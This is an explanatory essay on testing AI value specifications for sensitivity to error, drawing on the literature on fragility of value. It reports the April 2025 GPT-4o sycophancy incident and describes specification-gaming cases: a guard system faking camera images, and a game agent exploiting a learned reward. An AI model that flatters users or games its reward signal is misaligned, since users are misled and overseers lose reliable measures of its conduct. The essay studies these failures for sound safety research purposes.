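# Why testing a value specification for sensitivity to error requires knowing what the optimizer could reach

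## What a sensitivity check on a value specification is

A sensitivity check on a value specification tests how much worse the outcome would be if an AI system's stated goals contained a small mistake. Testers slightly alter the statement of what the system should bring about, work out which outcome the altered version ranks highest, and ask whether that outcome is still good. If every slight alteration leads to an outcome nearly as good as the best one available, the designers can tolerate some error in the specification. If any alteration leads to a terrible outcome, they have a problem, because they may already have made that mistake without noticing.

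A *value specification* is the statement of what to pursue that an AI system acts on. Designers write some specifications by hand and have systems learn others from data, such as people's ratings of a system's answers. Among the best-known written examples are two from companies that build chatbots. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how a model should follow instructions, resolve conflicts between them and behave safely. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as partly a target, not a claim about how OpenAI's models already behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* sets out the values and conduct that Anthropic intends for its model Claude. Anthropic thinks it likely that parts of its current thinking will later look misguided, perhaps even "deeply wrong in retrospect". Both documents shape behaviour through training, not as formulas that a machine maximizes, and what the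 trained model ends up pursuing can differ from the text.

A sensitivity check on a value specification assumes that the system will pursue the specification faithfully, and estimates how much damage the specification's flaws would then do. This differs from testing whether a model follows its specification. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), for example, describes a suite that measures how well models follow the Model Spec. A model could pass every item in such a suite and still do harm if the Spec itself were mistaken.

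### Where the worry comes from

The idea that a small flaw could do very large damage owes much to *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI. He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. To support this, he removes one value at a time and imagines what follows.

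Yudkowsky first deletes boredom, the human dislike of repetition. He imagines a mind with almost all of human value except boredom, which finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Next he imagines a mind that knows which feelings people enjoy, but not that those feelings should be about something real, so it feels as though it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. In the last case, the system makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them because the specification gave no value to conscious experience. He says he does not know whether this last case is possible.

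In each story, the specification is nearly right and includes most of what people care about, but the result is still close to worthless by the reader's standards. A companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of qualities, and holds that losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value.

The claim is narrower than its reputation. Yudkowsky grants that deleting some single components of value would leave plenty of value, and claims only that there is more than one component whose deletion alone would not. He writes that the full case rests on some 75 percent of his earlier posts and does not try to summarize it, so the essay itself offers only three thought experiments and a conclusion. These are enough to show that a small omission *could* be ruinous, but not how often small errors are.

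*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research proposal, addresses that second matter by turning the argument into a procedure. The procedure takes an accurate description of human values, modifies it slightly, optimizes the world strongly for the modified version, and judges the result by the original. The proposal points out that putting a minus sign in front of the whole specification is about the smallest edit possible, yet it produces the worst outcome the optimizer can reach. It also points out that small changes usually have small effects, and that this can be proved for some well-behaved kinds of specification.

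Suppose a heater can hold a room anywhere between 15 and 35 degrees, and the room's score falls by the square of its distance from 20, the best temperature. If the designer types 20.5 by mistake, the heater holds the room at 20.5 degrees and the score falls by 0.25 points. If the designer gets the sign wrong, the heater drives the room as far from 20 as it can, to 35 degrees, and the score falls by 225. The proposal states a belief, without giving numbers, that a non-trivial share of the approximate specifications that might end up in an AI system would lead to catastrophe under a plausible amount of optimization, and that a non-trivial share would turn out well.

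### Why test before deployment

Designers could skip this check, release the system and fix whatever goes wrong. That is sensible for many products, but it can let harmful behavior reach users, as happened in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

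In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to the mix of reward signals, the numerical scores that training pushes a model to raise. Those scores and their relative weights are a value specification in the sense used here. The update made several changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial to engineers on its own, but together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

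OpenAI tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, and the company released the update. By Sunday, 27 April, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. The full return to the earlier version began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

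So repair after release worked within days because OpenAI still had the old model and still controlled the new one. The case for checking in advance is strongest where one of those conditions might fail. Yudkowsky's imagined futures are the extreme case, where the lost values would not return because nothing that wanted to restore them would remain. Anthropic makes the same point more practically, arguing that training is imperfect, that a given model could turn out to have harmful values, and that people need to find and correct such flaws before they spread. In Anthropic's view, humanity need not get everything right, but it does need to avoid mistakes from which it cannot recover. The sycophancy case is also a reason not to trust advance testing too readily, since tests were in place but checked for the wrong problems.

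### The terms, and what a check needs

The specification, U, gives a score to every *outcome*, which is a way the world, or the part of it under consideration, could turn out. The *intended value*, V, is the score the designers would have written down if they could state exactly what they want. An *optimizer* is any system that searches among outcomes or plans for the one its specification scores highest.

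Two sets of outcomes are easy to confuse. The *reachable set*, R, holds the outcomes a given optimizer could bring about in its actual environment. The *examined set* holds the outcomes that the people running the check have listed, generated or sampled. The two sets may be the same for a simple machine, but they will differ for a general-purpose model. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that nobody can enumerate all the possible uses and outputs of such a model. A single reachable outcome missing from the examined set can overturn the check's verdict.

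A *perturbation* is a deliberate small change to the specification that stands for an error the designers may have made. It turns U into a slightly different specification, U′. Let x* be the outcome in R that U′ scores highest. The *loss* from the perturbation is then

loss = (highest V of any outcome in R) − V(x*)

Researchers in machine learning call this quantity regret. It is never negative, and it is zero when the altered specification still selects an outcome that is best by the intended value. A perturbation is small if the edit to the specification is small, but an edit of any size can cause a large or small loss. *Sensitivity* is how much loss a given set of perturbations produces, for a given reachable set and optimizer. Testers may report the worst or the average loss across the perturbations, and the two can differ greatly when most errors are harmless and one is ruinous.

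It follows that a check needs five inputs:

1. the specification;
2. the perturbations to apply to it;
3. the outcomes among which the optimizer chooses;
4. the strength of the optimizer, meaning how reliably it finds the highest-scoring outcome;
5. someone or something that judges the outcomes it finds.

The word "fragile" has no settled meaning until all of these inputs are specified. Some of Yudkowsky's first readers encountered this problem in the comments under his essay, collected as *What is human morals and metamorals?*. One objected that the central claim was not properly defined until somebody said which space of possible specifications to sample from and in what order, which is the second input. Another agreed that an imprecise specification would probably yield a dull universe if an agent pursued it relentlessly, but thought that only an agent with an overwhelming advantage over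 everything else could do that. That reader was disputing the fourth input. A third doubted that a blend of all human moralities would match his own, and expected that even a future which preserved human morals might horrify him. His point bears on the fifth input, since the verdict on an outcome can depend on who judges it. Two people who disagree about whether value is fragile may therefore agree about every individual case but have different inputs in mind.

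### Judging without a written standard

The definition of loss is hard to apply because it contains V, the intended value, which nobody can write down. If the designers could, they would give it to the optimizer directly, and there would be no errors to check for.

The testers can produce variants of the specification they have and compare the outcomes that the variants would select. If all the variants select the same outcome, the errors under test make no difference to what the system does, though that outcome may still be bad. If the outcomes differ, people judge which are acceptable. This relies on people often being able to recognize a bad life from a description, even when they cannot write a complete account of a good one. Yudkowsky's essay depends on the same ability. Without giving a formula for human value, he describes the future that follows from leaving out boredom and trusts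 his readers to find it dreadful, as most presumably do. He is in effect running a sensitivity check by imagination, in which he plays the optimizer and the reader judges the outcome.

The method assumes that the unknown error already in the designers' specification is similar in kind and size to the errors the testers introduce on purpose. It also assumes that people's judgments of a described outcome track the intended value reasonably well. Either assumption can fail, but without them, comparing variants would show only that the specifications disagree, not how much the disagreement matters.

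### An example with three plans

A small numerical case shows the whole check at work. An optimizer has to choose a production plan. Each plan has an output and a harm, measured in the same units, and the intended value is output minus harm. The example grants its designers no knowledge of this formula. They know that harm should count against output, but they are unsure how heavily, so they write

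U = output − w × harm

and pick a weight w that may be wrong. The correct weight is 1. The perturbations are changes to w, the examined outcomes are the three plans below, the optimizer is strong enough to find the highest-scoring plan every time, and the intended-value formula plays the part of the judge.

| Plan | Output | Harm | Intended value (w = 1) | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
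| Plan 1 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Plan 2 | 25 | 6 | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Plan 3 | 36 | 17 | 19 | 27.5 | 10.5 |

With the correct weight, the optimizer selects Plan 1, which has an intended value of 20. Comparing Plan 1 with each rival shows how wrong the weight w can be before the choice changes. Plan 1 has 5 more units of output than Plan 2 and 4 more units of harm, so it scores higher when 4w is less than 5, or w is below 1.25. Plan 3 has 6 more units of output than Plan 1 and 7 more units of harm, so Plan 1 scores higher when 7w is more than 6, or w is above about 0.857. The designers can therefore give harm 14 percent too little weight, or nearly 25 percent too much, and the optimizer will still select the best plan.

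Outside those limits, the choice changes to the cautious Plan 2 if the weight is above 1.25 and to the more harmful Plan 3 if it is below 0.857. Both plans have an intended value of 19 out of a possible 20, so the loss is 1, however much further the weight drifts. Even designers who forgot about harm and set the weight to zero would get Plan 3 and lose 1 point, so on these figures the specification looks robust.

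## Why the verdict changes with the set of outcomes

Plans 1 to 3 made the specification look robust because none of them could do much harm. Suppose a stronger optimizer can also carry out a fourth plan, which is too large for a weaker one. Plan 4 has an output of 1,000 and a harm of 1,000, so its intended value is 0.

With the correct weight of 1, the optimizer still selects Plan 1, which scores 20, over Plan 4, which scores 0. But Plan 4 has 970 more units of output than Plan 1 and 990 more units of harm, so it scores higher whenever 990w is less than 970, or w is below about 0.98. An error of just over 2 percent is therefore enough to change the selection. If the designers write 0.97, Plan 1 scores 20.3 and Plan 4 scores 30. The optimizer then carries out Plan 4, and all 20 units of value that Plan 1 would have produced are lost.

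When only Plans 1 to 3 were available, the designers could forget about harm completely and lose only 1 point. Now they lose everything if they underweight harm by 3 percent. The specification and the designers' possible mistakes are the same as before, and only the set of outcomes has grown. Testers who approved the specification after examining the first three plans would have done their arithmetic correctly.

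### How much a given error can cost

Plan 4 is so sensitive to the weight because its harm is so large. When the weight w is wrong, each plan's score is off by (1 − w) × harm. With a weight of 0.9, the error is 1 point for Plan 1, 0.6 for Plan 2, 1.7 for Plan 3 and 100 for Plan 4.

A general result connects errors in the scores to the loss. Let U be whichever version of the specification the optimizer acts on, and suppose that U and the intended value V differ by at most e on every outcome in the reachable set. Let b be the reachable outcome with the highest V, and x* the one with the highest U. Then:

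- V(x*) ≥ U(x*) − e, because the two scores differ by at most e at x*;
- U(x*) ≥ U(b), because x* has the highest U of all the reachable outcomes;
- U(b) ≥ V(b) − e, because the two scores differ by at most e at b.

Chaining the three lines gives V(x*) ≥ V(b) − 2e, so the loss is at most 2e. No lower limit holds in general. Suppose one outcome is worth 10 and another is worth 8, and the specification scores the better one 1 point too low and the worse one 1 point too high. Both then score 9, so an optimizer may choose the worse one and lose 2 points, which equals 2e.

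This helps anyone who can establish e, but e is a maximum over the whole reachable set, and testers can measure errors only on the outcomes they examine. With a weight of 0.9, testers who look at Plans 1 to 3 will find that no score is off by more than 1.7, and may conclude that the loss cannot exceed 3.4. They are right as long as the optimizer has only those three plans. If it can also carry out Plan 4, the true e is 100 and the limit on the loss is 200. The actual loss is 20, nearly six times what the testers thought possible. Examining more ordinary plans would not have helped them, because no plan with a harm of 17 or less has an error above 1.7.

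The proof uses the error at only two outcomes, b and x*. A specification can be badly wrong about any number of others without consequence, provided none of them gets the highest score. But overrating an outcome raises its score, so an optimizer searching for the highest score is partly searching for the outcomes that the specification overrates most.

This kind of error can occur even when no weight is wrong. Suppose a system guards a building and scores outcomes by what the security cameras show. As long as the cameras work, the score agrees with what the owner wants, and a tester who examines a thousand ordinary nights will measure an error near zero. But if the system can make the cameras show a false picture, it can reach an outcome where thieves have emptied the building and the score is still perfect. A weak system might never find that outcome, and the same scoring rule would then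 work well for years.

### A larger set is not always worse

The loss does not always grow with the reachable set. Suppose the optimizer can also carry out Plan 5, which has an output of 2,000 and a harm of 1,000. Its intended value is 1,000, far more than any other plan's. It does as much harm as Plan 4 and has twice the output, so it scores higher than Plan 4 whatever the weight. It also scores higher than the three small plans unless the weight is nearly double what it should be. An optimizer that underweights harm therefore chooses Plan 5, and the loss from underweighting goes back to zero.

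| Reachable plans | Best plan (intended value) | Choice if w = 0.9 | Loss if w = 0.9 | Weights with no loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Plan 1 (20) | Plan 1 | 0 | about 0.86 to 1.25 |
| 1 to 4 | Plan 1 (20) | Plan 4 | 20 | about 0.98 to 1.25 |
| 1 to 5 | Plan 5 (1,000) | Plan 5 | 0 | anything below about 1.99 |

Adding Plan 5 also makes it possible to lose by missing an opportunity. If the designers set the weight at 2, the optimizer chooses the cautious Plan 2, and the loss is 981. This is by far the largest loss in the example so far, but the designers still get an outcome worth 19, the same as Plan 2 would have given them before Plan 5 was added. A missed opportunity counts toward the loss in the same way as damage. People may worry less about a loss of 981 that leaves 19 than about a loss of 20 that leaves nothing, so testers should report the value of the chosen outcome alongside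 the loss.

Plan 5 also hides the error in the weight without removing it. If Plan 5 later becomes unreachable, an optimizer with a weight of 0.9 will choose Plan 4.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe the same problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function is the agent's value specification, and developers often have to learn it from people's choices or demonstrations. Developers have usually tested a learned reward function by training an agent on it and watching its behavior. Gleave and colleagues object that this can reveal the loss only in the test environment.

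Their illustration has three states, and a delivery robot can stand in for the agent. The customer most wants the robot to hand over the parcel in person, would accept it being left with a neighbour, and least wants it left in the rain. The robot has learned to rank handing it over first, leaving it in the rain second, and leaving it with a neighbour last. While the customer is at home, the robot does exactly what the customer wants, so watching it will not reveal the fault. The first time the customer is out and the robot cannot hand over the parcel, it leaves it in the rain.

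Some changes to a reward function are harmless in every environment. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Another is *potential shaping*, which assigns each state a number, then adds a reward when the agent moves to a state with a higher number and a penalty when it moves to one with a lower number. Over a whole run these rewards and penalties cancel, except for an amount that depends on where the agent started, which it cannot influence. Citing earlier work by Ng and colleagues, Gleave and colleagues report that for any addition other than potential shaping, there is some reward function and some environment where the best behaviour with the addition has nothing in common with the best behaviour without it.

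They also give a case at the other extreme, in which the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does. Every way of behaving then earns the same on average, so the loss is zero however wrong the reward function is. Comparing two specifications is therefore not enough to determine the loss. A measure of the distance between them can give an upper bound on the loss, as Gleave and colleagues prove for one such measure under certain conditions, but no measure can guarantee a lower bound above zero in every environment.

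### The case that small errors stay small

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) doubts that small errors in an AI system's values would ruin the future. She notes that the usual examples of fragility remove something entirely, such as boredom. In her view, they show that value is "not resilient to having components of it moved to zero", which implies little about the smaller errors she expects from a system that has learned to imitate people from a great deal of data.

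Grace compares human values with human faces. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, so one could call faces fragile. A child drawing from memory makes that kind of mistake, but a system that has learned from photographs almost never does. Leaving boredom out of human values is likewise the mistake of someone listing them from memory, and Grace guesses that writing such a list seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now.

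The production plans support her complaint about the examples but not her optimism. Deleting harm from the specification lost only 1 point when Plans 1 to 3 were the only options, but a 3 percent error was disastrous once Plan 4 was available.

The mathematics partly supports Grace's view. Suppose the scores vary smoothly with the numbers in the specification, and the reachable set is bounded and includes its own edges. Then as the error in those numbers shrinks to zero, so does e, and by the 2e result so does the loss. *Formalizing the fragility of values* points to an even better-behaved case, in which the values form a convex function (a single smooth bowl) and the best outcome moves only slightly. The general result does not require convexity. Without it, the optimizer may jump to a very different outcome, but that outcome will be worth nearly as much.

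In the production example, e is the error in the weight times the largest harm of any reachable plan. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1 point, the designers need to know the weight to within 2.9 percent when the largest harm is 17, and to within 0.05 percent when it is 1,000. The guarantee is possible in both cases, but it would be hard to judge how much harm matters as precisely as the second case requires.

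If nothing limits the scale of the plans, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the optimizer can run a project at any size, or not at all, and the project's output is always 99 percent of its harm. The right choice is not to run it. But if harm has a weight of 0.98 instead of the correct 1, the project scores 0.01 for every unit of harm, so the optimizer makes it as large as it can. The loss is 10 at a harm of 1,000 and 10,000 at a harm of a million. A weight that is slightly too high makes the optimizer turn down huge projects whose output slightly exceeds their harm.

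Both camps are therefore right about something. In any bounded set of outcomes, a small enough error in the weight is harmless, but any given error can cause an arbitrarily large loss, depending on the set. *Value is Fragile* describes hypothetical minds that control everything until the end of time, which is about as large a reachable set as anyone could choose. Grace has in mind systems that have learned human values to high accuracy. The two positions are compatible until someone states how accurate the specification is and what the system can do.

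Grace also writes that she does not know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. Plan 4 gives an example, but its figures were made up for the purpose. It proves that such a difference is possible but gives no evidence that any real plan is like it. Real candidates would be projects with enormous benefits and enormous costs, where the verdict depends on exactly how one counts the costs. Whether many such projects exist, and whether an AI system could carry them out, are empirical questions.

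Her comparison with faces also depends on the set of outcomes. A system that generates faces stays close to the photographs it learned from. But searching every possible image for the one that a face-recognition network scores highest tends, without extra constraints, to produce noise and odd patterns that no person would take for a face, even if the network was accurate on every photograph it was shown. So the comparison is reassuring about AI systems that propose plans resembling good plans people have made before. It is less reassuring about systems that search for the highest-scoring plan of any kind, which people will be tempted to use on unsolved problems.

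Grace also makes an argument that does not rely on faces. People's values differ, even after long reflection, and most people do not regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as worthless. An AI system with values in the human range would then be no worse, on average, than rule by other people. This is a fair objection to the idea that an AI's values must be perfect. But people with unusual values have so far had limited options, under laws and incentives that make most terrible acts unattractive. Grace counts the values that incentives can keep in line as part of the safe region, and grants that this part is probably smaller for more capable creatures.

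### What fragility depends on

Grace had raised her doubt earlier, in a post that started a long discussion among people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. She suspected that the fragility argument relied on an AI system taking over suddenly and its values then staying fixed, so that people would have no chance to correct them. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who reviewed the discussion, thought the participants were debating a claim that nobody had fully stated.

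Turner treats fragility as a measure of sensitivity to error, and sensitivity to the same error can vary with the *dynamics*, meaning everything that determines how events unfold from a given start. He contrasts a superintelligent system that maximizes a flawed account of human values with a milder one that picks at random from the better-scoring options. He also imagines recommendation algorithms arriving in a society that already managed the effects of such systems well. People there might have given up less of their attention and control, and flaws in the algorithms would have mattered less.

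Someone who expects a single powerful maximizer to take over quickly will call value fragile, while someone who expects many AI services to develop slowly, with tolerable incentives, will deny it. Turner proposed splitting the dispute into separate questions: which errors matter under given dynamics, which dynamics can withstand given errors, and what kinds of system people will build.

In the original discussion, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had instead pointed out that nobody had defined a "small" error. Two descriptions of value that a person would consider similar may be far apart in the way an AI system represents the world. The reversed sign is a tiny error when measured by the change in text, but it changes every score by twice the score's size, so e is enormous and the 2e result offers no protection.

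Wentworth also resisted Turner's emphasis on dynamics. He thought fragility was a useful concept only if people could study it once and reuse the answer in many scenarios, which they cannot do if every answer requires a full account of the future. He proposed scoring states of the world directly and treating the dynamics only as constraints on which states are available. The question is then which perturbations, under which constraints, ensure that the state that scores highest under the altered specification is still nearly the best under the original. Turner replied that this was basically what he had in mind, though he was not sure there were good theorems to find.

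Wentworth's constraints play the same role as the reachable set in the definition of loss, and they can express most of what Turner wanted, except for Turner's mild optimizer. With Plans 1 to 4 and a weight of 0.9, an optimizer that chooses at random between the two highest-scoring plans, Plan 4 and Plan 1, gets an average result worth 10. It therefore loses 10 on average, while a strict maximizer loses 20. The error and the available plans are the same for both optimizers, which differ only in how they choose.

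To suggest what a general theorem might look like, Wentworth sketched a toy model based on curvature. Start at the best state, b, and ask how quickly value falls as the world moves away from it in various directions. Near a smooth peak,

V ≈ V(b) − ½(k₁d₁² + k₂d₂² + …)

where each d is the distance moved in one direction and each k is the curvature in that direction. Mathematicians obtain the curvatures from the *Hessian*, the table of a function's second derivatives. If the constraints allow the world to move only in directions where k is near zero, every available state close to b is nearly as good as b, and errors hardly matter. If the constraints allow movement where k is large, an error that shifts the chosen state in that direction is expensive.

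The heater from the first example illustrates this if it also controls humidity. The room's score falls by the square of its distance from 20 degrees, as before, and by one thousandth of the square of its distance from 45 percent humidity. Setting the temperature target 10 degrees too high lowers the score by 100, while setting the humidity target 10 percentage points too high lowers it by 0.1. A device that could adjust only humidity would therefore look very robust.

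That result holds for errors that move the target by a fixed distance, but other errors behave differently. Suppose the designers mistakenly add a bonus of 0.1 for every extra degree and every extra percentage point of humidity. The device then heats the room to 20.05 degrees, which lowers the true score by 0.0025. It also raises the humidity to 95 percent, which lowers the true score by 2.5, a thousand times as much. The true score barely falls as humidity rises, so even a small bonus leads the device to raise humidity a lot. If the device could not raise humidity above 55 percent, the loss from humidity would be only 0.1. So in a direction where value is nearly flat, the loss may stay small only because the device cannot go further.

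Wentworth said that his model had a very long list of problems. One is that it describes value only near the best state, whereas stronger optimizers can go further from it. Plan 4 causes a hundred times as much harm as Plan 1, and measuring how value changes close to Plan 1 would not reveal that harm.

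## Stating which errors to test and how large they are

Testers need a list of errors to try. If they want to start with the smallest errors and stop when they reach ones too large to be plausible, they need a way to rank errors by size. The size of the edit to the specification is a poor guide.

Take five mistakes that the designers could make in the formula output − harm. The table gives the loss from each.

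| Error | Altered score | Loss, Plans 1 to 3 | Loss, Plans 1 to 4 | Loss, Plans 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm underweighted by 3 percent | output − 0.97 × harm | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Weight of harm doubled | output − 2 × harm | 1 | 1 | 981 |
| Harm left out | output | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Sign of harm reversed | output + harm | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Sign of whole formula reversed | harm − output | 1 | 20 | 1,000 |

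If the optimizer can reach only Plans 1 to 3, even reversing the whole formula loses just 1 point out of 20, because the worst of the three is still worth 19. Once it can also reach Plan 4, leaving out harm or reversing its sign loses everything, but doubling its weight loses only 1 point, far less than the 3 percent slip does. Adding Plan 5 again changes how the errors rank by the loss they cause.

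Measuring an error by how much it changes the scores also doesn't show whether the error is small unless we know which plans are available. Suppose one error understates every plan's harm by half a point and another understates it by 3 percent. The two are almost identical on Plan 3, which has a harm of 17 (0.5 and 0.51), but far apart on Plan 4 (0.5 and 30). The half-point error raises every plan's score equally, so it never changes the choice, while the 3 percent error leads the optimizer to choose Plan 4.

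It makes more sense to choose errors by how they might arise. Designers can leave out something that matters, weigh things wrongly, reward a means as if it were an end, or get a sign wrong. The damage from each kind of mistake depends on a different fact about the outcomes the optimizer can reach.

### An attribute left out

Designers may leave something out of a specification because they forgot it or cannot measure it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this with a model in which the state of the world is a list of attributes. People want more of every attribute, but the specification mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

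Under these assumptions, if the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the specification is at its lowest level there. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and put the freed resources into an attribute the specification includes. That would raise the score, so the state could not have been the best one by the specification.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and want to maximize the total of the four. Limited resources mean that the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. But well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers specify only revenue and engagement quality. If no attribute can go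 below zero, the optimizer ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. In the run that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot, the true total rises at first, then levels off and falls.

They acknowledge that an attribute at its minimum is not always a disaster. Their main theorem gives the condition under which omitting any attribute can do unlimited damage. For every level of value, the set of states that the resources allow and that are worth at least that much must be *compact*. Here, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that the resources don't allow or that is worth less than that level. If this condition holds, the optimizer will push value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

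The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), thinks this condition is too weak to show that optimization will do harm, because the omitted attribute may have a high minimum. Neth also thinks it is too strong, because it excludes any scale of value with a lowest possible score, and a flawed specification can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

In his example, value is happiness plus beauty, and the limit on resources is 2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20, with neither below zero. The best state has about 3.32 of each, worth 6.64. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. Value has then fallen if the world started with 3 of each, worth 6, but risen if it started with 2 of each, worth 4. The loss is about 2.4 either way, because it is the gap between the result and the best reachable state. Testers who want to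 know whether a system will leave people worse off than they are today therefore also need to know the starting state.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. The omission must then lead to a state worse than the best feasible one. The stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. The omission must then eventually make things worse than they are now.

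The production plans illustrate this, although they form a short list, whereas the model lets an optimizer shift resources a little at a time. Here the omitted attribute is freedom from harm, so its lowest level is the greatest harm any plan does. Among Plans 1 to 3, the best plan does 10 units of harm out of a possible 17, so Minimal Balance holds and leaving out harm causes a loss. With Plan 5 available, the best plan does 1,000 units of harm, the most any plan does, so Minimal Balance fails and leaving out harm causes no loss. The condition correctly shows whether there is a loss, but not its size, which was 1 with three plans and 20 with four.

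Neth also points out that the model covers only specifications that leave attributes out. Designers might include every attribute but combine them too simply, for example by adding two of them without weights because nobody knows the right weights. Or they might track something else that they believe rises and falls with what they want. Neth still thinks omissions are worth studying because much of what people value is hard to measure.

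### Every attribute present, but weighed wrongly

Part of *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines a specification that omits none of the attributes that people value. The specification gives a higher score for more of each attribute, but it can trade the attributes off against one another differently from how people would.

Their result uses the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible states where nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. If the feasible set is bounded, strong optimization under any such specification can do no worse than reach the least valued point on this frontier. For every point on the frontier, some specification of this kind leads there.

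If one state has at least as much of every attribute as another, and more of at least one, any specification that rewards every attribute will score it higher, so the optimizer ends up on the frontier. Conversely, for any point on the frontier, Cross and colleagues construct a scoring function that rises with every attribute and is highest, among reachable states, at that point. This function can be more complicated than a weighted sum, so the result covers many more errors than wrong weights.

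They illustrate this with an AI agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. It has accurate data on the number of meals served and on customer satisfaction, and its specification rewards both. Better ingredients cost more, so higher satisfaction means fewer meals. The frontier runs from a few excellent meals to a large number that satisfy nobody. Under some specifications that reward satisfaction, the agent will still choose the large number of unsatisfying meals.

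That may sound impossible, but it is easy to produce. Suppose meals and satisfaction both run from 0 to 10, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Let the score be

meals + satisfaction³ / 1,000

More satisfaction always raises this score, but the first unit adds only 0.001 and reduces the number of meals by about 0.05. Higher levels of satisfaction add more, but never enough to make up for the lost meals. The agent therefore chooses 10 units of meals and no satisfaction. If the owner values the two equally and adds them, this menu is worth 10, while a balanced one would have been worth 14.1.

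With this theorem, testers do not need to guess every way the designers might have weighed things wrongly. If they would accept the worst point on the frontier, no error in the weighing alone can produce anything they would not accept. When only Plans 1 to 3 are available, all three are on the frontier, since each has either more output or less harm than any other. The worst of them is worth 19, so the loss can never exceed 1. Adding Plan 4 puts a point worth 0 on the frontier. Adding Plan 5 removes Plan 4 from it, because Plan 5 has twice the output for the same harm. Plans 2 and 3 are then the least valued points on the frontier, and the largest possible loss is 981, the same as the loss from doubling the weight of harm.

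To use this shortcut, testers have to know where the frontier of the reachable set lies and be confident that the specification includes everything that matters. The theorem also shows only that a bad specification exists. Cross and colleagues stress that they have not shown how likely training is to produce one, which would require knowing how probable each specification is. Someone who expects the errors to be mild and ordinary can accept the theorem and still expect a good result.

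### A means scored as an end

Systems often learn a specification from people's choices, and people choose many things as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. An assistant that cannot tell which is true may conclude that she values vegetables for their own sake when she only eats them for her health.

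Marklund and colleagues constructed an environment with three states in which this leads to the worst possible result, even though it might seem to do little damage because it rewards a system for making progress the way a person would. Their states are abstract, but a musician's routine has the same structure. She spends most days waiting for an invitation, and a day of waiting is worth 0. When an invitation arrives, she must practise for at least one day, which is worth −1 because she dislikes it. She can then give the concert, worth 100, or put it off and practise for another day. After the concert she goes back to waiting.

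Suppose an invitation arrives on 1 percent of waiting days. If she performs as soon as she can, a full cycle takes 102 days on average and yields 99 points, or about 0.97 a day. Now suppose an AI system manages her schedule, and its specification gives a day of practice 5 points instead of −1. The normal cycle then scores 105 points in 102 days, or about 1.03 a day, while practising forever scores 5 a day. The system therefore has her practise forever, and her true average is −1 a day, the lowest that any schedule can produce.

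If invitations arrived on half of all waiting days, the same error would be harmless. A cycle would take four days and earn about 26 points a day, so the system would schedule the concert every time.

Marklund and colleagues prove the general version for their three states. Mix the true reward with the promise of later reward in any fixed proportion, however slight. If the final goal is worth enough and the chance of leaving the waiting state is low enough, an optimizer that follows the mixture will stay at the means forever. They identify two features of the environment behind this:

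- some states are very rewarding, but the system cannot visit them often;
- other states lead to those rewards and are easy to visit often, but are themselves worth much less than the average.

The theorem covers only this example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same features to cause problems in more complex environments, and they cite an earlier experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play Atari games with a learned reward function. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder to fetch a key and complete the level. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned function rewarded it for being close to success. It could keep earning this reward by standing on the ladder, but completing the level would have ended the game.

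To test for this error, testers have to examine whole sequences of events. Comparing single days would not expose the fault in the musician's schedule, because the flawed specification still ranks a concert far above a day of practice. Testers can find the fault only if they know how often the system can reach each state and how long it can stay there.

### A reversed sign

A minus sign in front of a correct specification sends the optimizer to the worst outcome it can reach, so the loss is the difference in value between the best and worst reachable outcomes. Testers can calculate this loss from those two extremes without knowing anything about trade-offs or return visits.

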